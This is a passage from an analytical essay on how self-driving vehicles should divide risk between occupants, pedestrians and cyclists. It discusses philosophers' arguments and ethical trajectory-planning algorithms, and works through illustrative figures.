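A defender of partiality could reply that the programmer is acting on Sherry's instructions. Kauppinen doubts that Sherry has a permission to favour herself that she could pass on to the programmer. It may be too much to ask someone to accept almost certain death for a stranger, but under a rule set before the journey she would have to accept only a minute chance of dying. This is a good answer to the complaint that morality is too demanding, but it doesn't settle who should carry the risk, because Peter's chance of dying is just as minute before the journey starts.

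Software also makes it harder to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Sherry might only be letting her car continue, but an automated vehicle that holds its course towards Peter may do so because somebody programmed or trained it to. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* argues that some constraint against doing harm must apply to these vehicles, but acknowledges that its precise form is unsettled.

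The comparison with a driver is also misleading because a manufacturer decides in advance. People excuse a driver who swerves in panic and hits someone, because she had no time to think. A manufacturer has months to think, and its decision applies to thousands of vehicles. It therefore can't use panic as an excuse, and needs to show that favouring the occupant is right.

### What loyalty allows

Someone who pays for a car might expect it to put her interests first. Boing Boing's *Mercedes' weird "Trolley Problem" announcement continues dumb debate about self-driving cars* (2016) objects strongly to cars that would sacrifice their owners. It argues that if people ought to sacrifice themselves for those around them, others should persuade them to do so rather than build the sacrifice into the product. But a car designed to always save its owner imposes a sacrifice on pedestrians, who haven't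 been persuaded to accept it either.

Professionals are often allowed to favour the people they serve. A defence lawyer works for her client even if she thinks he is guilty, and she doesn't have to balance his interests against the victim's. But she may not bribe a witness or lie to the court, and the American Bar Association's model rules let her break a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A taxi driver may choose the fastest route for his passenger and take the last space outside the station before another cab gets there, but he may not drive through a crowded crossing because she is late for a flight, however much she offers him. Both must follow rules that protect third parties, and those rules allow very little partiality when somebody's life is at stake.

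The legal analogy is also weaker than it looks. People tolerate one-sided lawyers partly because the opponent usually has a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. Nobody in the vehicle represents a pedestrian, so if its software counts only the passenger's interests, nothing else in the decision accounts for the pedestrian's.

Kauppinen allows that special obligations can matter. A parent, for instance, might not have to direct a danger towards her own child. But a sale is a poor basis for such an exception, because a buyer and a seller can't agree to cancel a third person's claim not to be run over. The manufacturer can serve its customers with better brakes and stronger seat belts, which protect them without endangering anyone. Customers can also fairly expect it to tell them the limits on how far it will favour them.

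### Does the vehicle know more about its own occupants?

Von Hugo's reported argument is that protecting the occupants may be the surer way to save somebody, regardless of who the customer is. Engineers have crash-tested the occupants' seats, while the software can only estimate a pedestrian's age, balance and next step.

The software should account for this kind of uncertainty in its probability estimates. Suppose its best estimate is that swerving raises a pedestrian's chance of survival by 60 percentage points and lowers the passenger's by 30. The first figure is less certain, but unless such estimates tend to be too high, swerving still saves more lives on average. If the software has already lowered its estimate of the benefit to the pedestrian because it might fail to save him, giving the passenger extra weight for the same reason counts the uncertainty twice.

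Sometimes the person a vehicle can more surely save is outside it. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes an automated SUV approaching a small car stopped across its lane. If the SUV carries on, the small car's passenger will almost certainly die. If it swerves into a concrete wall, the people in the small car will be unhurt, but the SUV's occupant will face a 30 percent risk of serious injury and a 2 percent risk of death. By von Hugo's reasoning, the SUV should save the passenger in the small car.

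The occupant's risk is low because he has a belt, an airbag and a crumple zone, and a pedestrian has none of these. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a steering controller for a vehicle that can either brake and hit a rigid barrier or brake and steer into pedestrians. The controller predicts the injuries on each path and chooses the less severe one, with up to two people inside the vehicle and up to four outside. Such a comparison will often favour pedestrians even if it gives them only the same moral weight as occupants, because the car already protects its occupants.

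In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (2020), Borenstein, Herkert and Miller worry that von Hugo's reasoning would encourage manufacturers to keep improving passengers' protection and neglect everyone else's. A vehicle can easily collect data about its passengers, and under his reasoning better data would justify giving them priority. The researchers also see responsibility shifting to people outside the vehicle, as in proposals that cyclists carry electronic devices to make themselves visible to automated vehicles. When the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng asked pedestrians to be lawful and considerate, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the original promise had been to eliminate traffic deaths without everybody first having to change their behaviour.

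If unpredictability supports any response, it is probably braking. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, agrees with Davnall that braking should be the default in a crash, though Davnall limits her full solution to single-vehicle cases. Neither proposal depends on who paid for the ride.

### Who brought the danger?

The user chose the trip and benefits from it, while the pedestrian didn't put a heavy machine on the road and gets no ride from it. Many people feel that this difference matters, and Kauppinen tries to explain why.

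Kauppinen begins with a case in which the people on foot are at fault. Tom, Dick and Harry are racing home from a party and jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. She can't stop, and she can only miss them by driving onto the footpath, where Sven is walking. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, even though staying on course puts three lives at risk instead of one. The three men created the situation, so they are "liable" to the harm, meaning that they have lost their claim not to bear it. They don't deserve to be hit, but in Kauppinen's view hitting them wouldn't wrong them, whereas hitting Sven would wrong him.

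He contrasts them with three marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road. The runners had every reason to think the route was closed to traffic, so they keep their claims, and the driver may steer towards one person to save the three. On his account, somebody is liable if she meets three conditions:

- She was in a position to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of forcing such a situation on someone.
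- She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

Anyone who can redirect the danger should normally direct it towards a liable person and away from one who is not.

Kauppinen next considers Jerry, whose well-maintained automated car suddenly careers towards Janey in a park. The car can avoid her only by driving into a ravine. Jerry chose to travel by car when, Kauppinen assumes, he had reasonable alternatives, and he should have known that cars occasionally go wrong, whereas Janey was only sunbathing. Kauppinen concludes that, because the programmer is a third party, the car should by default direct all or most of the danger at Jerry.

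Jerry took every precaution, so his liability is low, and ideally he and Janey would share the harm. Because they can't share a death, Kauppinen suggests that the car might divide the risk by choosing at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. These fractions are only illustrative, since his theory doesn't determine them. Software could carry out such a lottery in an emergency, although a human driver couldn't.

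The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin resist the idea that Jerry is responsible, because he did nothing that other users don't do and was just unlucky. Kauppinen answers that this clears him of blame but not of liability, which concerns who should fairly bear a harm that has to fall on somebody. This answer also fits the common view that driving is permissible. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) observes that most philosophers would sooner reject a theory of risk than accept that it forbids driving. Kauppinen's principle allows people to drive, but they may have to bear more of the harm when something goes wrong.

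A harder objection is that Janey benefits from traffic too. A lorry brought her lunch to the shop, and she may have come to the park by car. As with the contractualist argument, much depends on how equally people share the roles of passenger and bystander. Kauppinen's case is most convincing when the bystander seldom uses a vehicle.

It also fits some users better than others. A child in the back seat did not choose to make the trip. Someone who needs urgent hospital treatment has no reasonable alternative, and Kauppinen himself would fully excuse a driver who was a heart attack patient's only way of reaching hospital in time. A robotaxi's operator decides to send the vehicle out and profits from it, but is not on board to share the danger.

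Kauppinen admits that software can't yet apply his full principle, because it would have to distinguish reckless runners from lost ones within a second or so. He suggests that human drivers might take over where vehicles are likely to collide with people, but robotaxi companies have since removed the driver in busy cities. The duty-of-care rule against diverting danger onto bystanders would be easier to build.

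### What may a firm sell?

Berkey considers a car company's policy rather than a single crash, and focuses on the period of "hybrid traffic", when automated vehicles and human drivers share the road. His argument has four main premises. First, programming will strongly influence how unavoidable accidents turn out, because software can use data that no human driver could process in time. Second, programming that systematically favours occupants will shift risk onto people in ordinary cars. Third, automated vehicles will at first belong mostly to wealthier people. Fourth, it is unfair if the rich can buy safety by shifting risk onto those who can't afford to do the same.

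From these he derives a principle he calls Fair Risk Distribution. Firms should program vehicles so that the risks of the road fall as equally as possible on everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason to do otherwise. Reducing the total harm is such a reason, so the principle doesn't require extra deaths for the sake of equality. Berkey expects the two aims to conflict only rarely, because a policy of minimising total harm gives people in all kinds of vehicles roughly equal chances before anyone knows who will be where in an accident.

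In one of his cases, a bus has swerved into the path of an automated car on a narrow cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff with 30 passengers. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10 percent risk of death, and the bus almost certainly continues safely. A vehicle that always put its occupant first would stay in its lane, even though this would lead to about 28 expected deaths, compared with less than half of one if it drove into the wall.

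Berkey would give pedestrians and cyclists more than equal protection. They impose little or no risk on others, so he thinks people who choose to ride in vehicles should bear more of the risk. In his view, it may be wrong for a vehicle to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to save several occupants from very serious harm.

Berkey concedes, however, that if everyone could afford an automated vehicle, those who still drove themselves would be imposing an avoidable risk, and people in automated vehicles could fairly claim some priority over them. Robotaxis make this a practical question, since a passenger needs only the fare, and Berkey accepts that cheap rides would reduce the inequality. As access widens, his case for treating human drivers equally weakens, but his case for protecting pedestrians does not, because it doesn't depend on wealth.

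Carmakers could object that they already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars. Berkey finds that troubling too. He suspects that people overlook it because making most products safer for the buyer doesn't harm anyone else.

The commercial argument for partiality is harder to dismiss. Surveys suggest that many buyers want a car that puts them first, so partial vehicles might replace more human driving than impartial ones. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers cause 100 deaths, impartial automated vehicles 30 and partial ones 35. Replacing human drivers then saves 70 lives with impartial vehicles and 65 with partial ones. Partial vehicles would save more lives overall if they replaced about 8 percent more human driving.

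If that were the choice, Berkey would accept the partial vehicles. But he thinks firms could instead explain to buyers that an impartial car is still much safer for them than driving themselves. The invented figures give him some support, because where partiality makes so little difference to total deaths, it may give the buyer little extra safety to pay for. The totals don't show who dies, however. Hölzer warns that a system with fewer crashes overall could still shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users, so the 35 deaths might include more cyclists than before.

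Every passenger might be safer if nobody could use a vehicle that favours its occupants than if everybody did, a possibility the philosopher Todd Karhu raised in a 2019 talk on joint work with Tomi Francis. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019) does not give the reasoning, but a simple example shows how this could happen. If each such vehicle reduces its own passenger's risk by one unit and adds three units to passengers elsewhere, universal adoption leaves each passenger with two more units of risk on average.

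Berkey restricts firms less than his principle might suggest. He holds that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell vehicles that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for others to follow, because customers would otherwise buy from the rival and holding back would change nothing. But a company that is sure its competitor will launch such a car next month can reason the same way and go first, so the duty is weakest in the most competitive markets. Berkey says that a legal requirement would be ideal, and given this gap it may be the only form of the restriction that works.

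### Minutes and comfort

Most of these objections concern death and serious injury. Partiality about time and comfort is much easier to defend. If a vehicle takes a safe gap at a roundabout and makes the next driver wait two seconds longer, that driver loses very little, and on another day he will get the gap. Kauppinen does not object to users choosing their own settings where only minor harms are possible. He also denies that minor losses can simply add up until they outweigh a grave one. A driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide onto a thousand empty parked cars should choose the rockslide.

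Comfort and safety are often hard to separate, however. In the 2018 Uber crash, the vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, which Borenstein and colleagues quote, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the vehicle needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on the human operator to act, and the system wasn't designed to alert her. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end collisions as well as discomfort, so Uber also had a safety risk to consider. But its choice made Herzberg's safety depend on the operator noticing the danger without an alert.

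Even a tiny risk adds up across a fleet. Suppose the fleet in the earlier calculation, with its 500,000 rides a week, saves its ten seconds per ride by passing cyclists a little faster, and that this adds a 1 in 100 million chance per ride that someone dies. No passenger or cyclist could detect the change on a single trip. Over a year, passing faster would save about 72,000 hours and cause 0.26 expected deaths, or roughly one every four years. An operator that can estimate those figures can't defend the faster pass as a matter of convenience alone.

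## How can software divide risk among road users in ordinary driving?

An operator may know how many deaths to expect from its fleet, but each vehicle has to act on such estimates every few moments, with nobody reviewing the individual choices. The Delft planner can't act on them because its cost function penalises nearness to obstacles and has no term for how a collision would harm people. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) adds that term. Its planner, from the Technical University of Munich, estimates how much risk each candidate path puts on each road user, then scores the paths partly by how they divide that risk.

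### From a path to a risk for each person

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and the planner estimates the two separately.

To estimate the probability of a collision, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. For each moment, the network gives a most likely position and a bell curve around it, which is wider when the prediction is less certain. The planner compares these predictions with where its own vehicle would be on the candidate path and calculates the chance of a collision with each road user.

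Harm is a number from 0 to 1. It starts from how sharply a crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B:

Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed at impact, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it as a change in velocity. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who, with her bicycle, weighs 90 kg and is travelling at 20 km/h. They collide at a relative speed of 30 km/h, which changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

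A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that runs from almost 0 for a gentle bump to almost 1 for a violent crash. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, using the chance of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, sex, quality of life and property damage, and they don't rank death against a lifelong disability.

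A path lasts several seconds, so each person faces a series of risks along it. The planner keeps only each person's highest risk. This avoids counting the same possible crash many times, but a brief close pass can get the same score as a long spell at the same distance.

### Five principles in one score

The planner first removes any path that puts more than a maximum acceptable risk on someone, provided that a better path exists. It scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress:

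J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

If no path is acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and progress and looks only at risk. The ceiling is one of the five principles, and the other four make up the risk score:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk: the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. Keeping it low is the utilitarian part.
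- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, so it favours equality.
- J_M is the most severe harm that anyone could suffer on the path, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It gives priority to the worst-off.
- J_R takes off part of the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. It adds up r × R for each person, where R is her risk and r is her share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1.

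Each w is a weight. The maximin rule in Leben's algorithm compared chances of survival. J_M is stricter because it ignores probability, so a very unlikely head-on collision counts as much as a likely one. Since harm never exceeds 1, a larger γ shrinks the term and keeps unlikely catastrophes from dominating the score.

Responsibility can come from three things. Someone may break a traffic rule, which the planner detects by working out the area each person could lawfully reach and checking whether the collision would happen outside it. Someone may have had room to avoid the crash, like a driver who runs into the car in front. And everyone in a motor vehicle bears a small share of responsibility for bringing a heavy machine onto the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this principle will also discourage pedestrians from relying on the vehicle to stop when they step out. They concede, as Kauppinen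 does, that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

The formula for J_B divides by the number of road users, but the printed formula for J_R doesn't. With four people on the road, a cyclist with a responsibility share of 0.5 would have a negative weight (1/4 − 1/2), and the planner would improve its score by endangering her. The researchers say they want to rule this out, so J_R has to include the same division.

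A less obvious problem is that the equality term can make the planner raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives them 5 each. The second path raises the average risk from 3 to 5 but cuts the difference from 4 to 0, so the planner prefers it if the two terms have equal weights and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths. The problem isn't specific to these invented numbers, because for any number of people, adding risk to the safest person lowers the average difference by twice as much as it raises the average risk. A planner that never makes someone worse off merely for the sake of equality needs a w_E below half of w_B. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) make a related criticism of the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According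 to a summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that some can directly oppose each other.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only its own vehicle's risk, and a "standard" one, which ignores risk. They gave all the principles equal weights.

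Nearly all the risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everybody. The ethical planner left its own vehicle with slightly more risk than the selfish planner did, and other road users with much less. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most. Their risk fell by more than the vehicle's rose, although it was still higher than the risk to people in vehicles.

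The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers blame errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and they may be right. Still, the benefit to cyclists shows up clearly only in the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce. The researchers also left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle.

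### The cyclist again, with figures

The vehicle behind the cyclist on the narrow road could pass close, pass wide or wait. The table gives invented figures for each person's expected harm, in serious injuries per million manoeuvres. The second-to-last column shows the average difference in expected harm between any two of the four people, and the last shows the expected harm to whoever is worst off.

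| Option | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Following driver | Total | Average difference | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 16 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 16 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Waiting is the best option by total risk, equality and priority to the worst-off. It is still the best option if the planner takes responsibility into account. If the cyclist were riding recklessly and the planner counted only half her risk, the totals would be 8.2, 8 and 1.2, with waiting the lowest.

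A planner that looked only at risk would therefore never overtake. Even if the oncoming lane were empty, a wide pass would put a risk of 4 on the cyclist and 0.2 on the passenger, for a total of 4.2, compared with 1.6 for waiting. By the same reasoning, the planner would never start a trip. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and any usable planner has to accept some risk to move.

One solution is to measure injuries and delay in the same unit. Suppose a serious injury counts as much as 10,000 hours of lost time. With traffic in the oncoming lane, passing wide causes 8.4 more serious injuries per million manoeuvres than waiting does. Those injuries are equivalent to 84,000 hours of delay, or about five minutes per manoeuvre, so the vehicle should wait unless waiting would take longer than that. With the oncoming lane empty, the limit drops to about a minute and a half. Passing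 close is never the best choice, because it does more harm than passing wide and saves no more time.

These limits count only the passenger's time. The driver behind loses just as much time, so counting his delay too halves the limits. If a bus carrying fifty people were behind instead, the five-minute limit would shrink to about six seconds, even with the same risks. The limits therefore depend heavily on whose delay the software counts, as well as on the price of an hour.

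Dividing by the number of road users also affects this trade-off. With four people on the scene, the cyclist's 16 adds 4 to the average risk. If twelve more people are standing safely on the pavement, it adds only 1, while the passenger's delay counts as much as before. Geisslinger and colleagues average the risks so that the score stays in the same range however many people are present. But a planner that weighs this average against lost time is more likely to squeeze past a cyclist on a crowded street than on a quiet one, even when the risk to her is the same.

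The other solution is to set a ceiling below which people accept risk. A ceiling of 5 per million for any one person rules out the close pass but allows the wide one. A ceiling of 3.5 rules out both, and a ceiling of 20 allows everything. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their own ceiling with the same manoeuvre, and their vehicle stays behind the cyclist because overtaking would be too risky. The planner still needs the price to weigh time against risk among the paths that remain.

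A ceiling on the risk of each manoeuvre also doesn't limit the total risk to one person. If fifty vehicles pass the cyclist on her way to work, each adding a risk of 4 per million, she bears 200 per million for the trip. The Munich planner combines the risks of several possible collisions for its own vehicle, but doesn't do this for other people because it has less information about them.

### Who sets the price and the ceiling?

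Geisslinger and colleagues leave both open, along with the weights. They want all road users to agree on them, but also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different values. Individual choice makes little sense for the ceiling, because it mainly protects people outside the vehicle, and the researchers note that it matters to all road users. A passenger who chose how heavily delay counts would be weighing the cyclist's injuries against his own time, and a manufacturer would be doing the same on its customer's behalf.

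That leaves the choice to a public authority, and governments already make such choices, mostly without stating them as figures. They accept some risk when they set a speed limit so that traffic can move, and transport ministries put a value on time and injuries when they decide whether to build a bypass. The safety of human drivers is a starting point, though the researchers expect people to demand that automated vehicles be considerably safer.

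*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, also from Munich, proposes to assess the vehicles by comparing risks with benefits, as regulators do before they approve a medicine. This would at least make the figures public. But a patient who risks side effects also hopes to benefit from the medicine. When a vehicle overtakes a cyclist, the passenger gets most of the benefit and the cyclist may get most of the risk, so a favourable total doesn't show that the cyclist has reason to accept that risk.

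### Social value orientation

When a vehicle merges onto a motorway, the driver in the next lane may open a gap or close it, depending partly on how much he cares about other people. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate this from his driving. They use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person divides rewards between herself and someone else, and express it as an angle φ:

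utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

The rewards include progress, comfort and distance from other cars. At 0° a driver is egoistic and counts only her own reward. At 45° she is prosocial and counts both equally, and at 90° she is altruistic and counts only the other's. At −45° she is competitive and gains when the other driver loses.

The weight a driver gives another person, relative to herself, is tan φ. Suppose letting someone merge would delay her by two seconds and save him six. She should do it if tan φ is greater than 1/3, or φ is above about 18°. A vehicle that counted its passenger four times as much as a stranger would have a φ of about 14°.

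The software can't observe drivers' angles directly, so it has to infer them. Schwarting and colleagues first used recorded driving to learn which rewards would explain what people did. For each possible angle, the software then predicts how a driver with that angle would move by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only her own plan. The angle whose predicted path is closest to the real one is the most likely, and the software updates its estimate as the cars move.

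The researchers tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline was a model in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. Against this baseline, treating the merge as a game between egoists reduced the error in predicted positions by 5 percent. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted their behavior during the merge reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle continuously reduced it by 25 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing drivers to differ in how considerate they are.

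In one of the merges, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at first, then prosocial when he dropped back to let the other car in. Once it had merged, he closed the gap and looked egoistic again. His character probably didn't change twice in a few seconds. He may have noticed the other car late, or had no room to drop back earlier. Not knowing the reason matters little for prediction, but it is a reason not to treat the angle as a measure of anyone's morals.

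An automated vehicle also needs its own angle. Schwarting and colleagues say that this could come from the user or change with the situation, for example by becoming more competitive during a merge. They found that merging drivers are more competitive than others, so people would find such a vehicle easier to predict. That does not settle whether it should compete, and they also suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable. A single angle is too crude because the reward combines safety with time and comfort. A vehicle would need at least two if it may favour its passenger when a few seconds at a roundabout are at stake, but not when someone's life is.

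### Risk from the other person's position

A planner usually estimates risk from its own sensor data. Tolksdorf and colleagues think this leaves out the risk from other road users' positions. Suppose an automated vehicle overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and moves in ahead of it. The vehicle has tracked the car throughout and can predict its path fairly confidently, but the car's driver didn't know the vehicle was there. The manoeuvre is much more dangerous from her position because she is less certain about what the vehicle will do.

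They criticise the Munich planner for ignoring this difference and the difference in how badly a crash would hurt each party. They are right about uncertainty but overstate the problem with severity, since the Munich formula gives the cyclist and the car different figures for the same crash.

Their own planner has three settings. The egoistic one minimises risk as estimated from the vehicle's position, the altruistic one minimises risk as estimated from everyone else's, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. The researchers tested them in 683 simulated scenarios with T-junctions, merges and motorway traffic. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. At one junction, the egoistic vehicle turned left in front of an approaching car, while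 the collective one let the car go first. The average distance that the vehicle covered in a T-junction scenario fell only slightly, from 52.3 metres to about 52.

The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk. It put the vehicle in much more danger than the collective setting did without consistently making others much safer, so ignoring the passenger entirely is a poor way to protect other people.

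The collective vehicle also adapted to how well others could predict it. In one merge it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't. The researchers had to set others' uncertainty by hand as low, moderate or high, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. They also assumed that other people's best guess about the vehicle's path is always correct, so the model doesn't cover a pedestrian who is wrongly certain that the vehicle will stop. If the software rated him as certain, it would drive more assertively when it should hold back.

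### Learning from ethical costs

Planners with explicit formulas don't suit learned driving systems, but training can include similar costs. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error as it collects rewards and penalties. Their system earns rewards for speed, progress and smoothness. A separate cost combines the Munich formulas for average risk, equality and worst possible harm, and training looks for the best driving within a limit on it:

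maximise expected reward, subject to expected ethical cost ≤ η

The limit η resembles the Munich ceiling, but it applies to the expected total over a drive, so a system can meet it on average and still occasionally take a large risk. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the system learned little from them until the researchers made it replay them more often.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks at the strictest limit, on their scale from 0 to 1. The system without a risk cost used a simpler training method and had no limit.

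| System | Risk to others | Risk to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish cost (own risk only) | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |

As in the Munich simulations, most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, because a path that avoids a collision usually protects both parties. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering the risk to others also makes the vehicle itself safer, but their results show this only at the two stricter limits. At the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 against 0.031. Results also varied a lot from scene to scene, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

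One test scene was close to the cyclist case, with dense traffic in the oncoming lane. The ethical system stayed behind the cyclist, while the comparison systems tried to squeeze past. During the ethical system's training, the researchers estimated the chance of hitting cyclists and pedestrians from those people's recorded future movements, with some random error added. A vehicle on the road wouldn't have this information.

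Someone still chose the moral weights. The reward subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road, and 10 for hitting another vehicle. It adds 25 for reaching the destination. The ethical penalty is additional, but neither set of numbers is visible in how the trained system drives.

### Supervision by reasons

The supervising layer of Suryana and colleagues, which made the Delft vehicle overtake after 11.5 seconds, is easier to inspect. Each party's score stays at 1 until a tolerance runs out, then falls along a curve. For the person in the car:

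score = e^(−0.2 × (seconds spent close behind the cyclist − 10))

The score reached the threshold of 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds, close to when the simulated vehicle replanned. The method's main advantage is that an engineer can check the scores afterwards to see whose reasons prompted the change.

The policymaker's score falls in the same way as the vehicle moves into the oncoming lane, reaching 0.7 at about 1.8 metres past the centre line. A pass wider than this therefore improves the occupant's score by lowering the policymaker's below the 0.7 threshold.

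The ten-second wait also implies a trade-off between delay and risk, but a crude one, because the wait is the same whether the oncoming lane is empty or full. In the worked example, traffic in that lane raised the justified wait from a minute and a half to five minutes.

### What if the estimates are wrong?

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular overtaking manoeuvre will injure someone, and harm models are rough. Some conclusions hold even if the estimates are far off. In the cyclist table, the total for passing wide is more than six times the total for waiting, so waiting is very probably safer. The ranking of the two passes is much less certain. If the passenger and the oncoming driver each faced twice the risk shown, the totals would be nearly equal, at 16 for passing wide and 16.4 for passing close. When it is unclear which of two options is safer, a vehicle in ordinary driving,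 unlike in an emergency, can usually slow down and wait for a better one.

Consistent errors are more worrying than random ones, which partly cancel out over many trips. If the software underestimates cyclists' injuries by half, the effect on total risk is the same as counting each cyclist as half a person, and every vehicle in the fleet makes the same mistake. This could easily happen because the Munich harm curves come from reported crashes, and minor bicycle crashes often go unreported. The formula also leaves out the injuries of a cyclist who swerves into the kerb to avoid a vehicle, because she doesn't collide with it. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the model carries over into the ethical decision, and that they allow only for uncertainty about where others will go. An operator could reduce the problem by regularly comparing predicted injuries with real ones for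 each type of road user, including falls and near misses.

### The helmeted cyclist

More accurate estimates can also cause problems. Patrick Lin's objection about the helmeted cyclist, raised earlier for unavoidable crashes, also applies to overtaking. Suppose the vehicle has to pass because waiting would take too long, and a helmet cuts the cyclist's expected harm by 60 percent. Passing close now puts a risk of 6.4 on her, for a total of 6.6, while passing wide puts 1.6 on her, for a total of 7.6. A planner that minimises total risk therefore passes her close but gives a bareheaded cyclist a wide pass. The helmeted cyclist bears a risk of 6.4 and the bareheaded one 4, so wearing a helmet has made her less safe.

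A planner that gave priority to the worst-off would still pass wide here, because the worst-off person would then have a risk of 3 instead of 6.4. But combining principles doesn't always help. If the vehicle had to drive between two cyclists, only one of them wearing a helmet, a planner that equalised their risks would move closer to the one with the helmet, and she would lose part of the protection it gave her.

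The Munich model avoids this because it distinguishes only between people inside and outside vehicles, and treats all cyclists as equally fragile, with or without helmets. This makes its estimates less accurate for individual cyclists and may allow slightly more harm in total, but no cyclist gets less room for wearing a helmet. A minimum passing distance for every cyclist would have a similar effect.

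The objection has less force against counting a vehicle's weight. In the harm formula, people in a heavy car undergo a smaller change in speed, so a planner may direct more risk towards them than towards people in a light one. The extra weight protects whoever chose it, as a helmet does, but unlike a helmet it also increases the harm to whoever the car hits, so the car's occupants have a weaker complaint.

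## What do people want vehicles to do, and how much should that count?

Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to agree on the weights in a planner, and carmakers worry about what buyers will accept. Researchers have therefore asked people what they want vehicles to do. Most questions have been about unavoidable crashes, though a few recent ones are about ordinary driving.

### A car for other people

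Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015, with 1,928 participants in total. All lived in the United States and earned 25 cents for answering through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the resulting paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), with explanatory notes.

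In the first survey, 182 people considered a vehicle that could either kill its one passenger or run over ten pedestrians, and 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how vehicles ought to be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, the number of pedestrians ranged from 1 to 100. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved. The low figure doesn't prove that participants valued passengers more, because someone who counts both lives equally has no reason to make the vehicle swerve when one person dies either way.

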